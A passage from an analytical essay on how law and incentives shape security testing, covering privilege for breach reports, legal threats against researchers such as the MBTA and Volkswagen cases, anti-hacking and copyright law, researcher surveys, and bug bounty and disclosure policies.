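The reports that do exist probably make companies' security look better than it was. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company attacked had good security than when its security had been terrible, so the companies with the most to learn were the least likely to have a written account of what went wrong.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They covered one part of the market well, reaching lawyers at 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, but "about half" of 23 lawyers is 11 or 12 people. They took written notes because recording made participants uncomfortable, though they later sent everyone a summary to check. Some interviewees had a stake in the subject. Investigators sell reports and follow-up work, and breach lawyers get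 business from the belief that only they can keep findings confidential. The claims about what changed after Capital One depend on memory, and the changes may partly reflect the growth in ransomware attacks at about the same time, since those attacks are less likely to end in court.

But law firms' published advice supports the interviewees' account. Hinshaw's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?* tells companies to consider whether the vendor should write a report at all. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), by Debevoise, the firm that advised Capital One, recommends paying investigators from the legal budget and warns that sending a report to technical teams tends to weaken the claim to protection. It also advises that remediation "should not be part of" the investigation's scope.

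Debevoise also complains of a "Catch-22": an investigator who already knows a company's systems can respond faster, but a company that hires one in advance may lose protection for the findings. The firm suggests that two separate investigations can be an effective answer. None of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed had recommended this to protect findings, and the lawyers generally thought it too expensive.

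An October 2025 ruling may make reports easier to protect from disclosure. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, ruled for the electricity company FirstEnergy, whose shareholders wanted documents from its internal investigations into a bribery scheme. The corporate law firm Wachtell Lipton (2025) concluded that such documents can stay protected even if the findings also inform business decisions, as long as lawyers direct the investigation and its legal purpose is clear.

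The case had nothing to do with hacking, but lawyers who defend companies after breaches argue in *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (The Legal Intelligencer, 2026) that the same reasoning applies to breach investigations. They expect plaintiffs to reply that security staff usually start work on a break-in before anyone calls a lawyer, so they advise companies to involve lawyers immediately and have them define the investigation's scope and help shape the report. Even if more courts follow the Sixth Circuit, then, companies will still have a reason to put lawyers in charge of technical work.

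### Tests before a breach

Companies have much less chance of keeping a penetration test privileged if they commission it before anything has gone wrong. They can't plausibly claim to be preparing for a lawsuit when no one has been harmed, and courts tend to see such tests as ordinary IT work. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a breach in 2015, tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court did not allow this, and held that putting a lawyer in charge of routine audits did not make them privileged. But in a case about the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected communications with a consultant whose only job was to help a lawyer judge whether the company met the payment-card industry's security standard.

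Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues asked thought that this lack of protection deterred companies from testing more in theory than in practice, because the benefits of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. One lawyer pointed out that a company would face that risk only if it later suffered an attack through a weakness that its report had described.

The figures from the previous section suggest why this might be right. The threat of a court penalty raised the average cost of ignoring a known flaw from $2m to $3.5m. An organisation that found the flaw would therefore pay $3m to repair it, which is $1m more than the flaw would have cost on average if the organisation had never looked.

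But Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and that few lawsuits reach discovery. Suppose, generously, that the plaintiffs get to read the test report after one attack in five. The penalty then adds only $0.3m on average, bringing the cost of ignoring the flaw to $2.3m. The organisation would leave the flaw in place, and knowing about it would cost $0.3m instead of $1m. Weak enforcement therefore reduces both the organisation's fear of testing and its incentive to repair what the test finds.

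A breach may lead to a lawsuit, and the investigation report describes exactly the flaw the plaintiffs want to know about. This is probably why lawyers interfere more with investigations than with penetration tests.

Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they toned down assessments or removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". One had recently received a terrible assessment and told the testers to leave it as a draft. Another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. The lawyers argued that testing firms exaggerate problems to win more work. That may well be true of some reports, but a company that never sees a finding is in much the same position as one whose testers missed it.

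The interviews are weaker evidence about companies that never test. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who might have advised against a test before any outside lawyer heard about it. Outside lawyers who supervise penetration tests mostly meet companies that have already decided to test. Some of the lawyers worried that the lack of privilege put clients off thorough testing, but the interviews can't show how many clients were put off.

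### Would protecting the findings lead to more testing?

Kosseff, in *The Cybersecurity Privilege* (2016), argues that legal risk discourages companies from hiring security consultants, because plaintiffs and regulators can use the consultants' candid reports against the companies after a breach. Hiring the consultants through a lawyer only partly solves this, because existing privilege rules are poorly suited to preventive work. Kosseff proposes a separate privilege for cybersecurity professionals, like the one that covers psychotherapists, which would let companies learn about their weaknesses with less legal risk.

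A working group of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, made a similar proposal in 2020, but its version would let plaintiffs see the material if they had a substantial need for it and couldn't get it elsewhere. The group admitted that the argument for extending protection to work done before a breach depended on a "contestable assumption" that the risk of disclosure in court discourages good security.

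Schwarcz and colleagues found too little evidence for that assumption to justify the secrecy. Suppose testers report the statement link to the bank in March, the bank ignores them, and criminals use the link in October. If the report were privileged, customers might never learn that the bank had been warned, and a regulator might have trouble finding out. The bank would also have less reason to act on the warning. Schwarcz and colleagues add that companies might bring consultants into routine work, such as automated scans, just to keep the results out of court.

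They propose protecting only the response to a breach. The privilege would begin with the breach and apply no matter who investigates, so the bank could put an engineer in charge and ask for a full report with recommendations. It could share the report with its insurer, auditor or a regulator without losing protection in court. They also suggest extending the rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault.

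In return, companies would have to disclose the facts. One option is to extend a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, including, where applicable, the flaws that attackers exploited and the defences in place. A more ambitious option is to collect server logs, copies of disks and other evidence separately from the company's own investigation, and give them to plaintiffs during discovery. The payment-card industry has a partial precedent, in which a certified investigator must examine any breach of card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council.

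This kind of disclosure duty avoids a problem described in the previous section. Because the duty begins with a breach, a company can't escape it by declining to test. (It might, however, become less eager to detect breaches.)

Separating facts from analysis would be harder. The investigator thought he was stating a fact when he called a server vulnerable, but the lawyers thought it was an opinion. If companies write their own disclosures, their lawyers will probably have the same argument over every sentence. Disclosing raw logs would avoid this argument, but customers' lawyers and regulators may not have the expertise to interpret them, so Schwarcz and colleagues suggest requiring software that turns the evidence into a standard report.

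The proposal deliberately gives no new protection to penetration tests done before a breach. Customers could still demand the bank's March report, so the bank has a reason to repair the link, but its lawyers also have a reason to ask the testers for milder wording.

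## What happens to people who test without permission?

A bank can ask a firm it has hired to soften a report, but it has no such influence over a customer who finds the faulty statement link herself and plans to tell people. It can thank her, ignore her or threaten legal action. Such threats are fairly common against people who test without permission. They seldom lead to a lawsuit, and many recipients publish anyway, although others drop the work or keep quiet about what they found.

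### Two attempts to stop a conference talk

In 2008 three undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found flaws in the Boston subway's tickets and cards that would let a passenger travel free. They planned to present the flaws on 10 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the subway, heard about the talk and met the students on 5 August. The students agreed to write a three-page summary of the flaws, but wouldn't hand over the presentation.

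Three days later the MBTA sued the students and MIT. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), the MBTA argued that the talk would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by transmitting information that damaged its computers. Among other restrictions, it asked the court to forbid the students from saying publicly that the fare system's security "has been compromised". At a Saturday hearing, a judge granted a narrower order that still stopped the talk. A different judge lifted the order on 19 August. He thought the act probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, rather than telling an audience about a flaw, and he doubted that the MBTA had shown the $5,000 loss its claim required. The MBTA dropped its case against the students in October, and by December the two sides were working together.

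The lawsuit did little to keep the attack secret. The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the MBTA's own public court filings contained enough detail to repeat it.

The MBTA did have a fair complaint about timing. It met the students only five days before their talk, and according to EFF, the digital rights group that defended them, it estimated it would need five months to fix the tickets. It needed much longer. Two high-school students told GBH (2023), a Boston public broadcaster, how they and two friends had repeated and extended the MIT work. They had expected to find a new system, but one remembered thinking, "They haven't fixed anything." The cards still stored the passenger's balance on the card itself instead of in a central database, and the teenagers could write any amount up to about $300 onto one.

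Volkswagen had more success in court. In 2012 Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip inside car keys. When the driver starts the car, the car and the chip exchange coded messages that depend on a secret key, and the engine won't run unless the chip answers correctly. The researchers found three ways for someone who could get near both the car and its key to work out the secret and imitate the chip. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) describes one attack that needed two overheard exchanges and up to two days on a specialised computer. Another took about 30 minutes, and worked because many chips had an unlocked memory or a default PIN that anyone could look up.

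The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper. Normal notice for hardware is six months, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The chip maker reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013. By then Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could go to the High Court in London.

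Volkswagen's claim rested on confidentiality, since the researchers were about to publish a secret cipher they had extracted from software sold with a locksmith's tool. According to the legal blog post *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), the judge thought that the seller understood how the software could help criminals. He expected Volkswagen or Thales, the company that designed the cipher, to win at trial, and decided that the danger of car theft outweighed academic freedom. He ordered the researchers to leave out key sections, and they withdrew the paper. It appeared in 2015, after they agreed with Volkswagen to remove one detail that would have helped thieves.

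A Dutch court had reached the opposite decision in 2008, when a chip maker sued members of the same research group over a paper on flaws in a travel-card chip. The judge held that freedom of expression protected the paper and that the researchers had disclosed the flaws carefully. Volkswagen might well have lost if Garcia had stayed in the Netherlands.

The English judge's fear of car theft was reasonable, but thieves may already have had their own methods. Verdult and Garcia say they began the work because police could not explain some thefts and strongly suspected that thieves were using devices that bypass the immobiliser. The judge's order couldn't stop a thief who had worked out an attack independently, though it did keep the details from others.

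Whether the organisation won or lost made little obvious difference to the repair. The MBTA lost and the flaws became public, but some of them were still there 15 years later. Volkswagen won two years of silence. By the end of it, Verdult and Garcia understood that there were measures against the attacks that exploited badly configured chips, but the slower attack exploited the design of the cipher, which needed a complete replacement. In both cases the remaining repair was expensive, because it meant replacing a city's fare system or the electronics in cars already on the road. The danger may also have looked small, at least in Boston, where one of the teenagers thought that few people had exploited the flaw because doing so was so much trouble. In the earlier model's terms, R was high and h was low. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they count against the ideas that publicity always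 forces a repair and that an organisation will use a period of silence to make one.

Volkswagen and the MBTA later became friendlier to researchers. Garcia and other researchers told Volkswagen in late 2015 about flaws in its keyless entry systems. Insurance Journal's *VW’s Keyless Entry Systems Vulnerable to Hacking* (2016) reports that Volkswagen acknowledged the flaws and described the discussions as constructive, and that the researchers withheld details that criminals could use. The teenagers in Boston praised the MBTA's new head of information security and said it was in the MBTA's interest to work with them because suing the MIT students had been a public-relations disaster.

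However, a lawsuit can frighten people long after the organisation has changed. Bobby Rauch, another researcher who cloned the subway's cards, hired a lawyer before dealing with the MBTA in about 2022. The teenagers told GBH that he was afraid because of the MBTA's record of suing researchers, by then 14 years old.

### Trains, stolen files and Windows

Permission is harder to define when several parties have an interest in the same system. SPS Mieczkowski, a Polish workshop, serviced trains made by Newag and then couldn't start them. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why. They concluded that Newag had put locks in the software that disabled a train under certain conditions, for example if it had visited a competitor's workshop or stood idle for a long time. They presented some of their findings at a hacker conference in December 2023.

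Newag denied this and accused SPS of running a smear campaign to avoid penalties for late work. It sued the researchers in June 2024 for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and again in September for defamation and unfair competition. Both cases were still open in May 2025, according to *Research Threats*, an archive kept by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The two sides disagreed even about whether there was anything to repair. Dragon Sector had permission from the people servicing the trains, but that did not protect it from being sued by the company that wrote the software.

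In July 2024 a ransomware gang attacked the city of Columbus, Ohio, and demanded nearly $2m for 6.5 terabytes of data. Connor Goodwolf, a resident, examined what the gang had leaked and told a local television station that it included driving-licence details and prosecution records with information about victims. The city obtained a restraining order against him and sued for at least $25,000, on grounds that included negligence, invasion of privacy and conversion (wrongly treating someone else's property as one's own). The archive's entry ends with a final pretrial conference scheduled for September 2025. Winning the case could have kept residents from learning how much the gang had taken, but it could not have secured the city's network or retrieved the files.

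Columbus had one respectable argument, that each additional person who handles stolen records about crime victims adds to the harm. This might have justified an order against sharing the records, but it is a much weaker reason to stop someone from saying what kinds of records were stolen.

Microsoft had a better reason to object in May 2026, when a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws and code that exploited them. Users stay exposed to such flaws until Microsoft writes a patch and they install it. Microsoft responded that the researcher had not followed its coordinated disclosure process. It also mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement against people who facilitate cybercrime, which many security researchers took as a threat. Microsoft then clarified that it did not intend to take legal action solely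 over legitimate security research, which leaves open what it would consider legitimate.

### What the law leaves open

The customer who changed one digit in her link might have to consider several areas of law. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) deals separately with anti-hacking law, copyright, the rule against breaking digital locks, and contract. Protection under one often doesn't extend to the others.

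The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who use a computer without permission and to people who go beyond the access they have. The US Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not broken the act, because his job gave him access to the database, even though it was not for that purpose. Under the ruling, people go beyond their access if they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them, but not if they use a part that is open to them with a bad motive.

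This helps a customer who uses the bank's website in ways the bank dislikes, but it doesn't settle the case of the statement link. The bank would say that other people's statements were off limits, and the customer could reply that the bank had put no barrier in front of them. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to put part of a computer off limits, or whether that requires a technical barrier such as a password.

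The bank could also sue her for damages under the act if it had lost at least $5,000, but courts disagree about what counts as a loss. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court suggested in passing that losses should be limited to technological harm, such as damaged files. According to a review of later rulings described in *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (Pfefferkorn, 2022), lower courts followed this suggestion only where their own precedents already took a narrow view. Elsewhere, a court that found the customer's access unauthorised might count the cost of fixing the flaw as a loss. The bank could then try to recover the $0.5m repair cost from her, even though she had reported the flaw.

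Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research. This probably removes most of the federal criminal risk for a careful tester. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

State law may cover even trivial access. In October 2021 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* told the state of Missouri that one of its websites was exposing teachers' personal data, and delayed its story to give the state time to protect the data. The governor publicly accused the newspaper's reporter of hacking. Missouri law forbids examining information about another person on a computer without authorisation, and *Research Threats* points out that this might cover pressing the F12 key, which shows a web page's source code. The county prosecutor dropped the matter after about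 four months.

Section 1201 of the US copyright act forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote it to stop people from copying films and music, but software is also copyrighted, so the section can apply to someone who gets past the encryption on a printer or car that she owns. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, which last three years each, and one now covers good-faith security research. This exemption lets a researcher break the lock herself, but it doesn't let her distribute tools that others could use to check her result.

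Someone can also be liable under the section even when ordinary copyright law protects them. Apple sued Corellium, a company whose software imitates an iPhone so that researchers can study it. In December 2020 a federal court in Florida accepted that Corellium might make fair use of Apple's code, but held that it could still be liable for getting around Apple's locks. The bank's customer probably has less to fear here, because her link had no lock to break.

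The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime and has no specific defence for good-faith research. *Above the Parapets*, an article by disclose.io, says the government committed in late 2025 to revising the act. Until a new defence is in force, a British tester has to rely on the restraint of police and prosecutors. A new defence in criminal law would not necessarily help someone in Garcia's position, since Volkswagen's claim was about confidential information.

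A German case shows that whether a tester is punished can depend on what a court regards as a barrier. A programmer working for a customer of Modern Solution, which connects shops' stock systems to online marketplaces, found a database password in the company's software. The password gave access to customer data. He reported the flaw with the help of a blogger, the company denied that it existed, and he published his findings after the company took the service offline. In September 2021 police searched his home and took his computers. Prosecutors later argued that he had decompiled the program to get the password, while he said he had opened the file in a text editor and read it. A court rejected the case in June 2023 because the company had failed to protect the password, but he returned to court in January 2024 and was fined €3,000.

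Contract terms are the easiest of these tools for a company to use, because it writes them itself. Terms of service may forbid testing, reverse engineering or publishing the results, and neither *Van Buren* nor the Justice Department's policy makes such terms void. The company may not win much in court, since it would have to show that breaking the terms caused it a loss. But it can usually close the tester's account without going to court at all, which may be enough to end research on an online service. (Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) found that the terms of five AI providers differed substantially in how strictly they restrict researchers.)

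Agreeing to terms when reporting a flaw can also leave a tester worse off. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) summarises a talk in which Kendra Albert, a lawyer who advises security researchers, argued that such agreements silence researchers while letting companies leave the flaws unfixed.

People who test without permission may also risk breaking anti-fraud laws. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) covers research that relies on deception, such as opening an account under a false name. The bank could remove this risk by providing dummy accounts.

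### How many testers give up

Famous disputes can't show how often the law puts people off testing. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this from both sides, beginning with companies. Four experienced researchers, two academic and two independent, wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to test one of its products.

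Only 15 companies agreed. Five refused, 16 began talks but reached no agreement, and 39 never answered. Of those that agreed, 12 required advance warning of the findings and four required editorial control over the published report. One company that refused called the letter a "blanket request" to waive its rights under copyright law.

Academics got permission more often than independent researchers, from 13 of 33 companies compared with 2 of 20. These counts leave out companies that may never have received the request and those that stopped replying after the researchers avoided a phone call. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspect that companies see universities as harder to intimidate and think suing one would look worse. The comparison is only a rough one, because it rests on two academics and two independent researchers, and because 17 of the 20 companies that the independent researchers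 approached had no published disclosure policy, compared with 18 of the academics' 33.

Some companies may also have failed to reply only because nobody knew what to do with an odd email. Nine companies asked for a phone call, which the study's design didn't allow, so a more persistent researcher would probably have got permission from a few more. Even so, "ask first" is poor advice if about half of the companies don't reply, because a researcher who gets no reply has alerted the company without gaining any protection.

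Finding researchers to send the letters was difficult. Three people who had agreed to help changed their minds, and two of them were afraid that companies would retaliate. Some of their projects depended on company money.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people who had posted on mailing lists about security flaws. They invited 1,369 people, and 110 gave usable answers. Of these, 22% had received a legal threat over their research, and two people had been defendants in court. More than 38% agreed that concerns about legal challenges had made them decide not to study a particular target.

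The survey also asked about four other obstacles, such as a lack of computing equipment, because people might agree with almost any reason for not starting a project. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree that legal challenges were an obstacle as they were for the others. Among people who had received a threat, half strongly agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target, and 29% strongly disagreed. One respondent "sat on a vuln for a decade". Another decided that a threat "was meant to scare me into shutting up" and spoke out instead.

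The response rate was only 8%, so the results could be far off in either direction. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But people who had left the field because of a threat were less likely to be on the mailing lists, and those who had always chosen safe targets would have had no threat to report. About a quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action had still avoided a target for legal reasons.

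Doe and Whittaker (2026) give a more hopeful picture in *Under Pressure*. The two journalists (Doe is a pseudonym) used DataBreaches.net, a newsletter and social media to advertise an online survey about threats, and received 112 responses, 90 from researchers and 22 from journalists. About half of the respondents had received a legal threat, and 63% of that group did not retract or change their work.

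The sample isn't random, and people with threats to report were probably more likely to respond, so the survey doesn't show that threats have become more common since 2017. The 63% may also be too high, because the survey could have missed people who gave up the work altogether. Some of those who did retract said their employer made the decision. Of all respondents, 44% said fear of threats had affected their work, although the survey covered threats from criminals as well as lawyers.

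In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risk, and eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews help explain how people make decisions, but they can't show how common legal risk is, because Park and Thomas chose people who had run into it.

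*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that participants named contract law as a risk most often, well ahead of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 1201, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud followed, in that order. Reforms of anti-hacking law therefore do little to address testers' most common worry. Section 1201 ranked high despite the exemption, which participants said did not always remove their concerns.

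Some researchers carried on despite the risk. Others abandoned projects or, as one put it, "just bowed and pulled the talk". Several found flaws and told nobody, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three people said that strangers had offered them large sums for their stockpiles and their silence. One of them said they had refused but had considered accepting, because the money would have been enough to move their whole family to a better neighbourhood. A threat that scares a tester into silence can therefore make an attack more likely, because the flaw remains, the organisation may not know about it, and someone who would have reported it now has a reason to sell it.

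*Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026, but it can include only cases that became public. Most threats probably never do, since about 24 of the 110 respondents to the 2017 survey alone had received one. The archive shows what organisations do when they threaten someone, but not how often they do so, or how often they respond to an uninvited report by thanking the sender and fixing the problem.

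### Why a weak threat can still pay

Legal threats can backfire when the dispute becomes public. The MBTA embarrassed itself, spread the details of the attack and lost. A private threat carries little risk for the organisation that makes it, and the person who receives it may have no lawyer and not know whether the claim is sound. Participants told Park and Thomas that threats were disruptive and expensive for them even when the legal basis was doubtful and nothing came of them.

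Suppose that publication of the statement link would cost the bank $1m in lost customers and awkward questions, and that a lawyer's letter costs $5,000. If 37% of recipients withdraw their work, the letter saves the bank $370,000 on average. (This overstates the saving, since the 37% in Doe and Whittaker's survey includes people who only changed something.) If a letter that gets into the newspapers costs the bank a further $1m, sending it is still worthwhile unless the chance of such coverage is above about 36%. If most threats stay private, a bank that cares only about its own losses may well send the letter. It may also hope to deter the next tester, as the MBTA's lawsuit apparently did for years.

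The calculation changes if the customer has a lawyer. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often gave up as soon as the lawyer appeared on a client's behalf. If having a lawyer reduced the chance of withdrawal to 10%, the letter would save the bank only $100,000 on average, and would not be worth sending if the chance of publicity were above about 9%.

Access to that kind of help is uneven. Researchers who had worked in both industry and universities generally felt better protected in industry. Some universities defended their staff well, but participants' experiences with university lawyers were more often bad than good, and one participant warned that those lawyers "are not there to protect the researcher". Independent testers lack even this support, and the 2017 study suggests they are also less likely to get permission if they ask.

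## Why do some organisations invite testers while others still refuse?

The customer who found the statement link would run far less risk if the bank had invited people to report flaws, because she would know where to write and what the bank promised in return. The bank would also gain control over which systems she may look at, who judges her report and when she may talk about it. Organisations that strangers will test anyway have the most reason to invite testers on these terms. Organisations that few strangers ever look at lose little by refusing, and many still refuse.

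### How a bug bounty works

Suppose the bank starts a bug bounty. It first sets the scope, and if it leaves out the statement service, the customer can't claim a reward for the link. It also sets rules on methods. Some companies forbid almost any testing, so people may report flaws they come across by chance but may not look for them. diostatus (2026), a website that grades the disclosure policies of the Fortune 100 (the American companies with the highest revenue), quotes several examples. UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer, asks people to report flaws but prohibits penetration testing and active scanning. McKesson, a drug distributor, tells people not to "hack, penetrate, or attempt to gain access" to its systems.

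The bank can also choose its testers by running a private programme, which only people it invites may join, rather than a public one open to anyone. It can stop inviting testers who cause trouble.

The customer then sends in her report, often through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, companies that run bounties for other organisations. Someone has to triage the report, which means working out whether the flaw is real, whether another person reported it first, and how serious it is.

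The maintainers of curl, a free program that phones, cars and televisions use to transfer data, are unusually open about how they handle vulnerability reports. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, described a team of seven who received three or four reports a week. They replied within an hour on average, but checking a claim could take several days. Only a small fraction of reports described real vulnerabilities. For those, the team and the reporter agreed on how serious the flaw was and developed an initial fix.

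At the bank, the payment also depends on how serious the flaw is, and the bank makes the final decision on that. If it tells the customer that her flaw is minor, or that somebody else reported it last month, she can't check, because the other reports are secret. curl's maintainers want to make every report public once they have dealt with it, including the mistaken ones, and Stenberg lists this among the things a reporting system must allow.

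The bank could pay as soon as it confirms the flaw and then take as long as it likes to repair it. The Internet Bug Bounty was a pooled fund for open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Its rules, published by HackerOne (2026), instead delayed payment until a project's maintainers had repaired the flaw and announced it, and gave 20% of the reward to the project.

Permission to publish is the last thing companies grant testers. Apple doesn't reward anyone who publishes a flaw before a fix is available. JPMorgan Chase allows publication only after it has issued a fix, so testers who follow its policy can't publish flaws that it never fixes. McKesson doesn't allow testers to tell anyone outside the company about a flaw. Procter & Gamble is the only company that diostatus grades "full safe harbor", because it promises not to sue good-faith testers and waives the terms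 of service that would restrict their testing. But even Procter & Gamble requires testers to get written permission to publish.

These terms can make inviting testers worthwhile for an organisation that would otherwise avoid tests. In the earlier model, the organisation lost $0.25m on average by testing because each discovery cost it $2m on top of the repair. If a silence clause cut that cost to $0.5m, it would gain $0.2m on average from the same test. The clause doesn't harm customers if the organisation repairs the flaw, as it would if the repair cost $0.5m. If the repair cost $3m, the organisation would leave the flaw unrepaired and its customers wouldn't find out.

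Kendra Albert objects that such agreements, described in the previous section, undo the bargain behind coordinated disclosure. Under that bargain, testers agreed to wait before publishing, and companies made repairs because publication was coming. Schneier on Security quotes its own 2007 conclusion that telling the company first remains "a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

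### What persuaded organisations to invite testers

Netscape began paying people to report flaws in its web browser in 1995, but few companies copied it. Microsoft held out until 2013, the year bounties began a steady rise, according to Bugcrowd's history of them. The US Department of Defense followed in 2016 with its Hack the Pentagon programme. By March 2024, outsiders had reported more than 50,000 vulnerabilities in the department's systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

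The best early evidence about motives comes from NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil-society groups in 2015, and one of their working groups surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 companies that make or operate technology.

The working group sorted the companies into "more mature" and "less mature" according to how they handled flaws. Among the more mature, four in five said they had a disclosure policy because their customers cared about security, and two-thirds called it part of their corporate social responsibility. Just over half (54%) said it reduced their costs. About three-quarters (76%) had looked at their own procedures, and just over half had studied what their peers did.

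These reasons are flattering, and a company that adopted a policy after a public humiliation might well give the same ones. The working group also admitted that its sample consisted of volunteers already interested in the subject. The survey received hardly any answers from open-source projects, which complained that the questions were written for businesses.

Researchers' answers suggest that some organisations have a less flattering motive for inviting testers, which is to keep flaws from becoming public. More than a quarter of researchers had published a flaw after a company missed a deadline, and another 20% had seriously considered it. A company can often prevent this by replying to researchers, but not if it has no disclosure policy. Most researchers (70%) expected updates on the investigation, but only 15% expected money.

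Competition from criminals and brokers who buy flaws probably matters most for widely used products. Google paid out $17m in bounties in 2025 and once paid $605,000 for a single Android vulnerability, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. A flaw that opens millions of phones is worth a lot to an attacker, so Google has to offer enough to make reporting attractive. But this competition can't explain why most organisations invite reports, because most of them pay nothing. Fewer than one in five of the more mature companies in NTIA's survey had a bounty.

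Mandates worked quickly where an authority had the power to impose them. CISA's 2020 directive required US federal agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, whether or not they wanted reports from outsiders.

### Who still has no way to report a flaw

In June 2026 the newsletter *this week in security* checked the websites of the Fortune 100. Its article *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report security flaws* found that 30% had no clear way for an outsider to report a flaw. The newsletter found a disclosure policy or bounty at 65%, though it often needed a search engine to do so. Of the programmes it counted as bounties, 47% paid nothing, so they were effectively disclosure policies.

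This is still a large improvement. NTIA's working group cited a HackerOne count from about 2015 in which only 13 of the world's 100 largest listed companies had a disclosure programme. The lists of companies differ, so the comparison is rough. A narrower measure is the use of security.txt, a small file, kept in a standard place on a website, that tells people who find vulnerabilities whom to contact. Eight of the Fortune 100 had one in 2021 (Krebs on Security, 2021), and 27 had one in 2026.

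Smaller companies are probably well behind. The security firm Rapid7 (2021) found that disclosure policies were much rarer below the top 100 companies in the Fortune 500. Dark Reading reported that technology was the only industry in which most companies had one, and that nearly 80% of the others had none. The share of companies with a policy has probably risen in the five years since.

Grades for individual companies from the website diostatus, dated 20 June 2026, can be used to compare sectors. The table covers the first 80 companies on the website's list. An entry is "disputed" if a table submitted to the website listed the company as having a route but the website's own check didn't find one.

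| Sector | Companies | No route found | Of which disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and card companies | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Technology | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Health care and drugs | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Insurers (not health) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Oil and gas | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The data are rough. The website lists a policy for Nationwide, an American insurer, but the policy's British email address suggests that it belongs to the building society of the same name. It lists nothing for General Motors, whose bounty NTIA's working group had praised as an example to others. The word "route" also overstates what some companies offered, since five of the eight banks and card companies had only a contact, with no graded policy.

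But the gap between banks and oil companies is too wide for a few errors to explain. Regulation doesn't explain it either, because refineries and pipelines are regulated too. Banks have millions of customers who log in every week, and some of them will notice possible security flaws. Few people log in to an oil company's systems, so it receives fewer reports of flaws and has less reason to set up a way to receive them. Health insurers are a problem for this explanation, because Elevance and Centene hold millions of people's records, yet diostatus found no way to report a flaw to either company.

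A company that gives outsiders no way to report flaws isn't always refusing to hear about them. It may pay for private penetration tests, or nobody may have thought of publishing an address. But neglect can have the same effect as refusal. When Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, found flaws in doorbell cameras made by Eken, it couldn't find anywhere to report them and wrote to the general support address. According to Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?*, Eken replied only after an article about the flaws had appeared, and said the emails must have gone to spam. Eken eventually fixed the flaws.

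Answering vulnerability reports costs money, but publishing a contact address for them in a security.txt file takes minutes, so cost is a poor excuse for having no address at all.

### Does an invitation lead to repairs?

Websites with disclosure policies seem to be more secure. *VDPCollect* (2025) compared 3,462 of them with 9,423 popular websites. It confirmed cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, on 0.16% of the sites with policies and 0.49% of the popular sites. The popular sites were also nearly twice as likely to use outdated software components with known vulnerabilities.

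The first difference is based on few cases, about six sites compared with 46. Companies that already keep their software up to date are also more likely to publish a policy, so the comparison can't show that the policies led to repairs.

Some organisations promise very little in their policies. HCA Healthcare, a hospital chain, tells people that sending a report doesn't create "any obligation for us". UnitedHealth says it won't discuss or confirm security issues, so someone who reports a flaw may never learn whether the company fixed it. In NTIA's survey, 95% of researchers expected a company to tell them when it had resolved a problem, but only 58% had received such a message. Some of the rest may have reported flaws that the company fixed without telling them.

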